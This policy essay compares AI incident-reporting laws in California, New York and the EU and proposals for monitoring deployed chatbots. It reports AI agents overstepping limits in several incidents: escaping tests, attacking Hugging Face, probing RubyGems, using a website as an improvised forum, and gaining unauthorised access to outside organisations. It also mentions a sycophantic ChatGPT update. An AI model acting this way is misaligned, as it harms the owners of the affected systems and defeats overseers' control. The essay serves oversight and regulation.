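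Reports in New York go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Developers must submit their summaries of risk from internal use quarterly unless the office agrees to another schedule, whereas a developer in California can set its own. The New York office can also make rules, and might use that power to ask for more detail. It may recommend changes to the law in its first yearly report, due in 2028. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act. The insurance publisher IRMI gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

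The original bill would have let the attorney general read developers' unredacted safety plans and required a third party to review them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In the final version, the new office, rather than the attorney general, oversees the act.

### SB 243 and the count of crisis referrals

California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to report routine statistics. Operators must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, which includes referring them to a crisis service such as a hotline (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). From 1 July 2027, operators must also report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, giving the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and describing their protocols (Public.Law, *Business and Professions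 Code section 22603*). The office then posts the data online.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Companion chatbot operators |
| What they report | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Crisis referrals and protocols |
| When | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of a determination or reasonable belief | Yearly |
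| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Office of Suicide Prevention |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 July 2027 (reporting duty) |
| What the state publishes | Anonymised totals from 2027 | Anonymised totals from 2028 | The reported data |

Of the three laws, only SB 243 would require data reflecting any of the rise in suicidal conversations, and only if the product counts as a companion chatbot. The count of referrals for 2027, including any rise after an update that January, is not due until July 2028. It is also a single total for the year, so it would not show whether referrals rose before or after the update.

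The count also can't be converted into a rate. The report may contain "only the information listed", which protects users' identities but excludes the number of users and conversations. OpenAI's voluntary figures from October 2025 were more useful in this respect because they gave shares of users.

The number of referrals also depends on how well the operator's system detects suicidal thoughts. Operators must use evidence-based methods to measure these, but the law does not say which ones would be suitable, according to Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots*. Suppose that an operator has 1,000,000 conversations with signs of suicidal thoughts in one year and detects half of them. The next year it has only 800,000 but detects 90 per cent. Ignoring false alarms, its referrals are:

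1,000,000 × 50% = 500,000

800,000 × 90% = 720,000

The published figure rises by 44 per cent even though the number of these conversations falls by 20 per cent and the operator does its job better. A newspaper would very likely report this as a worsening crisis. An operator worried about the headline could keep its count down by making its detector less sensitive. If the law also required operators to report the number of users and the detector's error rates, readers could tell whether the problem was getting better or worse.

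### Whether federal law has displaced the state laws

In November 2025, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose a provision in the annual defence bill that would have overridden state AI laws, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). The following month, President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation, and New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later, according to the National Law Review. An executive order does not repeal state laws, though it can direct federal agencies to act against them.

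Both laws appear to have survived so far. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (September 2026) still refers to "inaction by Congress". Illinois has followed California and New York with a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Like the RAISE Act, it also lets the state office designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's. Developers can then choose to follow the federal rule instead, but a developer that does so and breaks the federal rule also breaks the state law.

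### Logs, orders and the case for narrow duties

Under SB 53, Cal OES receives, reviews, passes on and summarises incident reports, but the act does not let it demand the logs behind a report, inspect a developer or order a change to a model. A developer that redacts a document it publishes under the act must keep the full version for five years, but the act has no such rule for incident records. The Attorney General can subpoena company records and ask a court to order changes, as in the OpenAI case, but this requires an investigation and then a lawsuit. New York's developers will send the same short statement, and the reporting provisions of the state's act do not entitle its office to the logs either.

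California may go further. On 18 November, two days after the lawsuit, the state published recommendations from its Government Operations Agency, which had consulted four outside experts. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists wider incident reporting, baseline standards set by the state, independent testing throughout a model's development and use, and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The Legislature would presumably have to pass most of these proposals.

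If a state could only shut down a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, it would probably hesitate to use such a drastic power over an ordinary fault, such as a system for detecting suicidal users that misses too many of them. FDA similarly hesitated to withdraw useful drugs before it gained the power to order new warnings. The proposed standards might solve this problem if they allowed the state to order smaller corrections.

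There is nonetheless a respectable case for having started with so little. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describe a dilemma. AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench policies that don't work, while waiting leaves the public exposed. Their answer is to begin with duties that produce evidence, let companies design their own precautions because they have most of the expertise, and give public bodies the means to check what they say. (One of the report's authors now works at Anthropic and another at Cal OES.)

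Narrow duties also have practical advantages. FDA has decades of experience handling millions of reports a year, but Cal OES is new to AI, and that volume could easily overwhelm it. A report about an escaped agent rarely needs to include private conversations, which avoids most of the privacy objections to Canada's bill. A small developer can also comply without a large legal department. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher whose work influenced SB 53, told CalMatters that the law's effect would depend heavily on enforcement and resources, LAist reports. His group had found that only three of 13 AI companies regularly reported incidents, so even a modest duty could improve on voluntary practice.

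The evidence argument for a reporting duty is weaker if the duty collects very little evidence. A threshold of 50 casualties in one incident would have excluded the 27 cases that led to ticagrelor's new warning. SB 53 did not require a report of the Hugging Face attack, which was probably the most informative AI accident of the year. Ziosi and colleagues themselves say that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

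SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend every year from 2027 whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This requirement does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

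## The European Union's reporting duties, researcher access and power to withdraw a model

California's reporting rule did not cover the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI notified the European Commission's AI Office of it, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act for the makers of general-purpose models. The Act lets the Commission demand information from these companies, test their models and have a model taken off the market. A separate law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), gives outside researchers a right to data from very large online platforms and search engines. The EU therefore has counterparts to most parts of the drug system, but some do not apply yet.

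| Provision | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55: incident reports on the most advanced general-purpose models | Applies since 2 August 2025 |
| AI Act, Articles 91 to 93 and 101: information requests, evaluations, corrective measures and fines for these models | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
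| AI Act, rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
| DSA, Article 40(4): vetted researchers' access to data | In operation since 29 October 2025 |
| DSA, extra duties for ChatGPT | Due by January 2027 |

The postponements come from an amending law, the AI Omnibus, as 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports.

### What counts as a serious incident

Article 55 covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The company must track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay", according to the text in Prighter's *General-purpose AI models*.

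The act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One death is enough, whereas California's usual threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

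"Without undue delay" is vague, so the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice adds deadlines. Companies sign the code voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused. A company that hasn't signed must still report, but it can argue about what counts as undue delay. Article 73 sets similar deadlines for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers.

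| Harm | Code of Practice | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |
| Breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 if the breach is widespread |

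Under the code, the deadline runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved. The company must report even if it only suspects that the model caused the harm, as long as this is reasonably likely. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The first report may be brief, but the company must eventually describe the chain of events, the victims and the root cause, including the model's relevant inputs and outputs. That is considerably more than the short and plain statement California requires.

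Two other provisions of the code are relevant to the weaknesses of chat logs. Under the first, signatories should look beyond their own records, for example to police and media reports, social media and research papers. Under the second, they should include any pattern in their monitoring that may be connected with the incident, such as data on near misses.

Suppose a teenager in the EU died after months of conversations with ChatGPT like Adam Raine's, and the family told a newspaper. OpenAI would struggle to argue that it had no incident to consider. It could still deny that ChatGPT had contributed to the death, and the AI Office would not have the conversations unless the company supplied them. If conversations about suicide merely became more common after an update, the company would have no clear duty to report the increase. Under the code, the AI Office would learn of such a pattern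 only as part of a report on a death or injury that the company had already linked to its model.

Companies that sell high-risk systems will have to do more. Article 72 requires them to set up monitoring that actively collects and analyses data on how a system performs throughout its life. Article 73 requires them to report incidents to the authority of the country where the harm occurred, investigate them, and avoid altering the system in ways that could hamper a later inquiry into the cause. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days and inform the Commission. These duties resemble drug safety rules more closely than Article 55 does, but they depend on rules that the EU has postponed, and an ordinary chatbot would usually not count as high-risk.

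### What OpenAI reported and what it left out

OpenAI treated the Hugging Face attack as a serious incident. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, agrees that it was one, but warns that similar future incidents may not be reportable. The statutory definition depends on an incident's results, and an agent that breaks into a company's servers without doing lasting damage may not have caused any of the four listed results. A serious breach would still be reportable under the code.

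According to 高, Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. OpenAI could still have sent a report after the post appeared.

OpenAI did not file a report on another incident. In September 2026, independent security researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. OpenAI also had not reported a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an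 improvised discussion forum.

Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the duty fairly narrowly, and notes that the act leaves unclear how severe an incident has to be. OpenAI may well have been right that neither case was serious. But the company made that judgement itself, and the AI Office could question it only after outsiders had published the facts about RubyGems. Drug companies have less room for such judgements, because FDA also wants reports of non-serious events, though it gives companies longer to submit them.

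OpenAI has since announced an internal procedure for reporting such behaviour faster and disclosed further cases. But according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), members of the Commission's Scientific Panel, independent experts who advise it on the act, raised the concern in October that many incidents go unreported.

### From a question to a recall

The Commission has three main powers over general-purpose models, and exercises them through the AI Office.

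Under Article 91, the AI Office can require a company to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to check whether it complies. The request must give a reason and a deadline. This is the power that could cover usage data, because the article doesn't limit requests to documents the company has already written. The AI Office could presumably ask how often a safety filter fires and how often it misses. The article doesn't mention conversations, and a demand for them would also have to satisfy EU data-protection law, which gives extra protection to health information.

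Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself if the company's answers were insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through its programming interface or to its source code. An evaluation can show how a model responds to a thousand test conversations about suicide, but not how many real users have had such conversations. The AI Office would have to ask the company for that number under Article 91.

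Under Article 93 the Commission can ask the company to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can require measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the company, and if the company offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding. A company that ignores a request or gives misleading information faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The basic penalty in Canada's Bill C-34 uses the same percentage.

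The power to require a smaller correction, such as a better filter, matters most in practice, like FDA's power over labels. But Article 93 has none of the deadlines in FDA's procedure, so a company that disputes the evidence may be able to prolong the dialogue. The Commission also has no experience of using this power. Unlike a drug regulator, the AI Office would have to work out from scratch what a recall means for a model that thousands of other companies have built into their own software.

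In September 2026 Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, reminded developers that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Regnier was describing what the law allows. The strongest measures the Commission is known to have taken so far are requests for information.

### The first requests for information

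The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, who has represented AI developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had until then been very cooperative. More than 30 developers received requests, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web. Companies whose models carry systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. Some of the questions did not concern incidents. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission also asked about copyright.

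Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in October that the requests to the makers of the most advanced models covered security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used". Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that the security questions included whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of. The request about monitoring is the closest any public authority in the EU has come to asking about developers' usage data. It isn't known whether the AI Office asked for the results of that monitoring or only for a description of how companies do it. From a description, the Office could learn that a company has a detector for suicidal users, but it would need the results to learn how many of them the detector misses.

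Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. The requests to them concerned two incidents from the summer: the Hugging Face attack and one in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. Without its Article 91 powers, it would have had to rely on those documents. The Commission has not announced that either company broke the law.

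Lawyers dispute whether it can. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such activity and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping from a test. An unnamed Commission official answered that the Commission will not enforce the act during testing, but that the act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

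Article 55 partly supports the Commission's position, because it requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. But that duty applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and a company could argue that an experimental model it has never released does not yet make it such a provider. The Commission's position is sensible, since an escaped agent that reads people's data harms them just as much if the model was unreleased, but a court might not accept it. The exemption is irrelevant to harm from a released chatbot, so this doubt does not arise there.

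### How a researcher gets platform data

The DSA regulates online services, whether or not they use AI. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them. Article 40(4) of the act gives vetted researchers access to these companies' data, including data that the public can't see. It had little effect until the Commission adopted detailed rules, which took effect on 29 October 2025. A request now goes through these steps:

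1. The platform publishes an overview of the data it holds, with examples of datasets and ways of giving access to them.
2. The researcher applies through a central online portal. The applicant must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, explain why the project needs the data and how it will protect them, and promise to publish the results free of charge.
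3. The Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, vets the application. A researcher may also apply to the coordinator at home, which gives an initial opinion. The deciding coordinator has 80 working days.
4. If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a reasoned request, which sets the conditions of access. For sensitive data it may require a secure environment in which the researcher can analyse the data but not take them away.
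5. The platform has 15 days to object, on only two grounds: that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative.
6. The coordinator decides on the objection within another 15 days. The platform can also ask for mediation.

The research must concern systemic risks in the EU or the measures a platform takes against them. These risks include serious negative consequences for people's physical and mental well-being, so a study of how a service treats suicidal users would qualify. Eighty working days are 16 weeks, or 112 days, which makes the longest ordinary procedure

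112 + 15 + 15 = 142 days

or nearly five months, without mediation or the time a company needs to prepare the data. That is slow for a product whose maker may replace the model in the meantime. It is still faster than the two years the news publishers needed to obtain ChatGPT logs in court.

Unlike Anthropic in its pilot, a platform under Article 40 does not choose the researchers, and it can't object that a finding would be wrong or unwelcome. The trade-secret ground for objecting may be the weak point in these rules, because a company could describe the error rates of its safety filters as confidential, and coordinators have had little time to work out how to judge such claims.

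At least one project under Article 40(4) concerns AI. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, draw readers away from news sites.

A weaker right, in Article 40(12), covers data that anyone can see on a platform. Researchers can use it without being vetted by a coordinator, and it is open to non-profits too. The Commission has concentrated its enforcement on this right. In October 2025 it provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data. That December it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the DSA, one of which was obstructing such access. The fine was well below the maximum the DSA allows, which is 6 per cent of worldwide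 turnover. The case established that the Commission will fine a company partly for keeping researchers out, which no American regulator can do.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It is the first AI chatbot designated under the Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*), three and a half times the threshold. The company has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, so in December 2026 researchers cannot yet use Article 40 to get data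 from it.

The designation's scope is unsettled. People use ChatGPT mostly to chat, and many chats never involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the decision does not appear to separate chat from search. They compare the case to that of Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging service. If the designation likewise covers only ChatGPT's search function, the DSA would apply when someone asks ChatGPT to find a nearby clinic but might not when the same person describes wanting to die.

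The law could be read more widely. Article 34 requires a designated company to assess the risks from its service "and its related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function is arguably such a system. The same model writes the replies in both functions, so it would be odd to assess its effect on users' mental health only when it has looked something up. But the law defines a search engine by its ability to search websites, and OpenAI could fairly say that a private conversation doesn't involve searching them. The Commission will have to take a position when it reviews OpenAI's first risk assessment.

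| Data | Can a researcher get them from 2027? |
|---|---|
| What ChatGPT displays publicly | Yes, under Article 40(12), but conversations are not public |
| Records of searches, sources cited and results shown | Yes, under Article 40(4), if a coordinator approves |
| Safety flags, error rates and totals for the chat function | Only if the chat function counts as a related system |
| The text of private conversations | Doubtful, for the same reason and because of data-protection law |

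Public data are valuable for studying social networks, where posts are the product, but nearly useless for studying chatbots, because an ordinary conversation appears only on its user's screen. Researchers therefore depend almost entirely on vetted access. Unlike the Canadian bill, the DSA does not expressly exclude conversations from this access, and a coordinator could in principle let researchers study a sample in a secure environment. OpenAI's EU company is Irish, so Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Méan, would make the decision. It would probably first ask why totals were not enough.

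The designation also allows the Commission and the Irish coordinator, under Article 40, to demand whatever data they need to monitor compliance, without waiting for a researcher to request it. OpenAI must also pay for a yearly independent audit. It chooses the auditor, but the auditor is entitled to see all relevant data. These duties do not apply to Claude and other chatbots that have not been designated, though they may fall under the AI Act.

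### Where the EU falls short of drug regulation

The EU has no equivalent of FAERS for AI. The AI Act provides for a public database that lists high-risk systems but not the harms they cause. Companies send incident reports on general-purpose models to the AI Office, but the act does not require the office to publish them, even as yearly totals like those California has promised. Outside researchers, who found much of the evidence on rosiglitazone, will therefore not be able to search the reports for patterns.

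The AI Office has opened three channels for complaints and tips, according to 高: a complaint tool for the public, one for companies that build on somebody else's model, and a confidential one for whistleblowers. All three will be useful, perhaps the whistleblower channel most of all. But the public complaint tool is for alleged breaches of the law, so a mother who thinks a chatbot made her son's delusions worse has no obvious provision to cite. FDA, by contrast, accepts a patient's report of any suspected side effect.

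Developers also do not have to regularly supply the figures needed to calculate a rate. The DSA comes closest, because it makes online platforms and search engines publish their average number of monthly users in the EU at least every six months. OpenAI's figure of 159.1 million is a denominator that the company must publish, and NHTSA has no equivalent for robotaxis. But it covers only people who use the search function, and the law requires no matching count of conversations in which ChatGPT handled a crisis badly. The AI Act lets the Commission ask for such counts, but only by sending a new request.

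*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit, which checks the models, had 36 staff shortly before its powers took effect. With more than 30 developers receiving requests, that is about one person per developer. Each person has more to check if some of those developers have several models, but other AI Office staff, outside experts and a newly appointed lead scientific adviser can help. FDA also regulates thousands of products, whereas only a handful of companies make models with systemic risk. Still, each of those companies can assign far more people to answering a request than the AI Office can assign to checking the answer. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission faces criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

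National authorities, which will receive the reports on most high-risk systems, are further behind. Each member state had to name a single point of contact for market surveillance by 2 August 2025. By March 2026, eight of the 27 had reportedly told the Commission that they had done so.

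## Proposed rules for reporting, access and corrective power

The reporting laws in California, New York and the European Union mainly require developers to report individual serious events. None requires a chatbot company to report, monthly or quarterly, how often its product gave a dangerous reply and how many people were using it. Several groups of researchers and the head of one of the companies that would have to supply the information have proposed ways to give governments more of it.

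### Who would send what to whom

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) proposes that governments connect three kinds of information that different organisations hold. The company whose servers run a model knows how much people use it and in which industries. The developer of an application knows what its users are trying to do. Evidence of harm mostly comes from other sources, such as incident reports, surveys and employment figures. A government that linked the three might find that many employers screen job applications with the same model, so that a bias in it shuts the same people out at all of them.

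The proposed list of data that governments could request includes the number of users, total use by industry and region, the purposes of requests (therapy, for instance), declined requests, closed accounts, and chat logs from users who consent. OpenAI both develops and operates ChatGPT, so it could provide most of this data alone. But when the language-learning company Duolingo builds a product on OpenAI's model, Duolingo holds the users' data and expects OpenAI to keep the requests it processes confidential. A rule that applied only to model developers would therefore miss data held by companies like Duolingo.

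In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose something closer to FAERS. Developers would have to report a narrow class of severe events, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches. Users and businesses that build on a model could voluntarily report lesser harms. A central office would send each report to the agency with expertise in that field, so a report about a faulty medical device would go to FDA. The four Stanford researchers compared 11 existing reporting systems. They prefer reports of actual events to periodic statements of risk because event reports leave a company less discretion, though OpenAI's handling of the RubyGems case suggests that a company would still have a lot. They also accept that event reports can't show how large a risk is without data on how much a model is used, which is among the data Stein and colleagues would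 collect.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends the same mixture of compulsory and voluntary reporting. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report, and three of the four Stanford researchers worked on it, so its agreement with their proposal is not independent support. The report would let agencies pass anonymised findings to other developers. It also suggests that a developer might be exempt from some compulsory reporting if it did enough verifiable testing before release and published a summary. This exemption is hard to reconcile with the report's own argument that reporting is needed because even well-designed precautions will not prevent every harm.

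In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose a scheme in which anyone affected by an AI system could report a bad experience. The organisation running the scheme would look for patterns across the reports and act on those it found. An informal version of this worked in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. People posted examples on Twitter, and the company withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues think that likes and reposts served to pool the complaints. But flattery is easy to show in a funny screenshot, and long Reddit threads about users' "spiritual delusions" brought no comparable response.

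Dai and colleagues compare two American databases to show why pooling matters. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to the bank, which must answer it. They know of no enforcement action or law that resulted from the complaints as a whole, although academics have found worrying patterns in them. Staff who monitor VAERS, the federal database on vaccines, look instead for side effects reported unusually often after a particular vaccine. Analyses of VAERS reports helped to establish that the raised risk of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after COVID-19 vaccination was largely confined to younger men.

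In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that each leading developer give a team from an outside organisation such as METR ongoing access like an employee's. The team would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and how the company trains them. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did, and by November it had begun working with its evaluators. That month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined possible legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of development. Legislation in Congress has largely stalled, but that could change when Democrats take control of both houses in January, according to Stanton (2026), in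 *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. But bank supervisors work for the state, while METR works on terms it agrees with the company. Those terms allowed Anthropic to heavily redact the October 2026 assessment. A law would have to specify who appoints the evaluators, who pays them and what they may publish.

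The plan also deals mainly with other dangers. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 covers biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development, according to Quartz (2026). Evaluators with an employee's access could presumably also examine usage data on suicidal users, but Amodei does not list this among their tasks.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed plan for access to the logs themselves. For high-risk applications, a developer would provide a secure connection to its event logs, with random noise added to protect individuals, and to records of what the system did and which model version was running. Approved academics could take limited samples, accredited auditors could see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could compel disclosure of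 the rest.

| Proposal | What it would collect | From whom | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stein and colleagues | Amount and purposes of use, misuse statistics, incidents | Hosts and application developers | Governments and AI safety institutes |
| Gailmard and colleagues, Bommasani and colleagues | Severe events, and lesser harms by choice | Developers, users and businesses | Specialist agencies, with some public access |
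| Dai and colleagues | Accounts of bad experiences | Anyone affected by the system | Whoever runs the scheme: the company, a customer or an outside body |
| Amodei | Safety practices, incidents, training methods | Leading developers | Embedded evaluators |
| Strauss and colleagues | Logs, system records, model versions | Firms with high-risk applications | Academics, auditors and regulators |

### An invented query about a model update

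Strauss and colleagues would send data out to researchers. A distributed query, as in Sentinel, leaves the data where they are. Suppose that several families tell a regulator that a chatbot has begun to describe methods of suicide since its last update. The regulator and the developer agree on a program, and the developer runs it on the records of 50 million users from the four weeks before the update and 50 million from the four weeks after. The program counts the users who received at least one such reply:

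Before: 6,000 ÷ 50,000,000 = 12 per 100,000 users

After: 9,000 ÷ 50,000,000 = 18 per 100,000 users

The rate has risen by half, and 3,000 more people have received a harmful reply. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because with counts this large the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates is only about 1.45 to 1.55. A sample of 250,000 users from each period would have contained about 30 cases and then 45, giving an interval of roughly 0.95 to 2.4, which is consistent with no change.

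An auditor would still have to rule out some more mundane explanations. The 50 million may not include every user. If the developer left out people who had deleted their history or who reached the model through another firm's app, the rates describe only the remaining users. The auditor would compare the totals with server or billing records and check that the developer left out the same kinds of people in both periods. To confirm that the developer ran the agreed code, the auditor could add a few hundred artificial conversations to the records and see whether the count rose by the right number.

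The detector that decides which replies are harmful is a likelier source of trouble. Suppose that the true rate was 20 per 100,000 throughout, and that the developer improved its detector when it updated its model:

Old detector, which finds 60% of cases: 20 × 60% = 12 per 100,000

New detector, which finds 90% of cases: 20 × 90% = 18 per 100,000

The whole increase would then come from better detection. The auditor can insist that the developer run the same version of the detector over both periods. This may not be enough, because the new model may word its replies differently and the old detector may recognise them less well. Somebody also has to read a random sample of replies from each period, including ones the detector classified as harmless.

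A change in who uses the chatbot can have the same effect. In the next table, more people use it for emotional support, but each group's risk stays the same.

| Purpose | Rate in both periods | Users before | Cases before | Users after | Cases after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 50 per 100,000 | 2.5 million | 1,250 | 10 million | 5,000 |
| Everything else | 10 per 100,000 | 47.5 million | 4,750 | 40 million | 4,000 |
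| All users | | 50 million | 6,000 | 50 million | 9,000 |

A shift that large is unlikely within a few weeks, but a smaller one could easily explain part of the rise. The program should therefore return separate counts by purpose, age group and country, so that the regulator can work out what the rate would have been if the mix of users had not changed.

If the figures hold up after all this, they show that harmful replies became more common after the update, but not that the update was the cause. People might have asked the chatbot different questions because a celebrity's suicide was in the news or exams had started. The developer could provide much better evidence if it had first released the update to a random tenth of its users. Both groups would have been exposed to the same outside events, so any difference between them would be due to the update or to chance. Even then, the logs would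 seldom show what the extra 3,000 people did with the information.

### What a law would have to specify

Gailmard and colleagues and Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators to start with a narrow definition of reportable events. This keeps the first reports few and comparable but, as in California, leaves out a slow rise in a kind of reply spread over millions of conversations. A legislature could add a trigger based on rates, such as a 25% increase over the previous month in a kind of reply the regulator has defined.

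A 2022 US law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which Gailmard and colleagues cite, sets a reporting deadline of 72 hours after the operator becomes aware of an incident. Like California's deadline, this does little if the company isn't looking for incidents, so a reporting rule triggered by a rate would work only if the company also had to calculate that rate on a fixed schedule.

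Regular statistics would make many queries unnecessary. Bommasani and colleagues report that the 14 developers scored in the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index averaged 15 per cent for openness about the effects of their models in use, their lowest average in any area. A useful minimum would be the numbers of users, conversations and harmful replies for each model version and quarter, under definitions that the company can't change by itself. If the chatbot company in the example had published these figures, anyone could have seen the rise.

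The query also depends on old records. If the developer deletes conversations after 30 days and the families complain in the third month, nothing remains from before the update. Keeping all conversations for a year would solve this, but it would create an enormous store of private material that could attract hackers, the police and litigants such as the publishers who sought ChatGPT's logs. Keeping them for only a random 1 per cent of users might be a reasonable compromise. In the example, that would be 500,000 people in each period, with about 60 cases before the update and 90 after, and a confidence interval for the ratio from about 1.1 to 2.1. A sample of this size could detect a 50 per cent rise but not a 10 per cent rise.

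Outsiders can't request internal research they don't know exists. Strauss and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of generative AI papers from five large companies between January 2020 and March 2025. After dividing the credit for joint papers, they counted six on behavioural subjects such as sycophancy and persuasion, and none on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. The companies may have done no such research or kept it private. Outsiders could tell which if companies had to enter each study of harm to users in a register when it began, and its results when it ended. Canada's bill would cover only research a company has already conducted or commissioned. Companies might avoid research that could embarrass them if they had to publish the results, so a register probably needs a companion duty to study certain subjects.

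Outsiders also need to know how often a detector is wrong. An auditor who read 400 flagged conversations chosen at random could estimate the share of false alarms to within about five percentage points. Estimating the share of missed cases takes far more reading, as OpenAI's figures on suicidal users illustrated. The accredited auditors that Strauss and colleagues envision could also test the detector on conversations the developer had never seen and publish its error rates without revealing its design.

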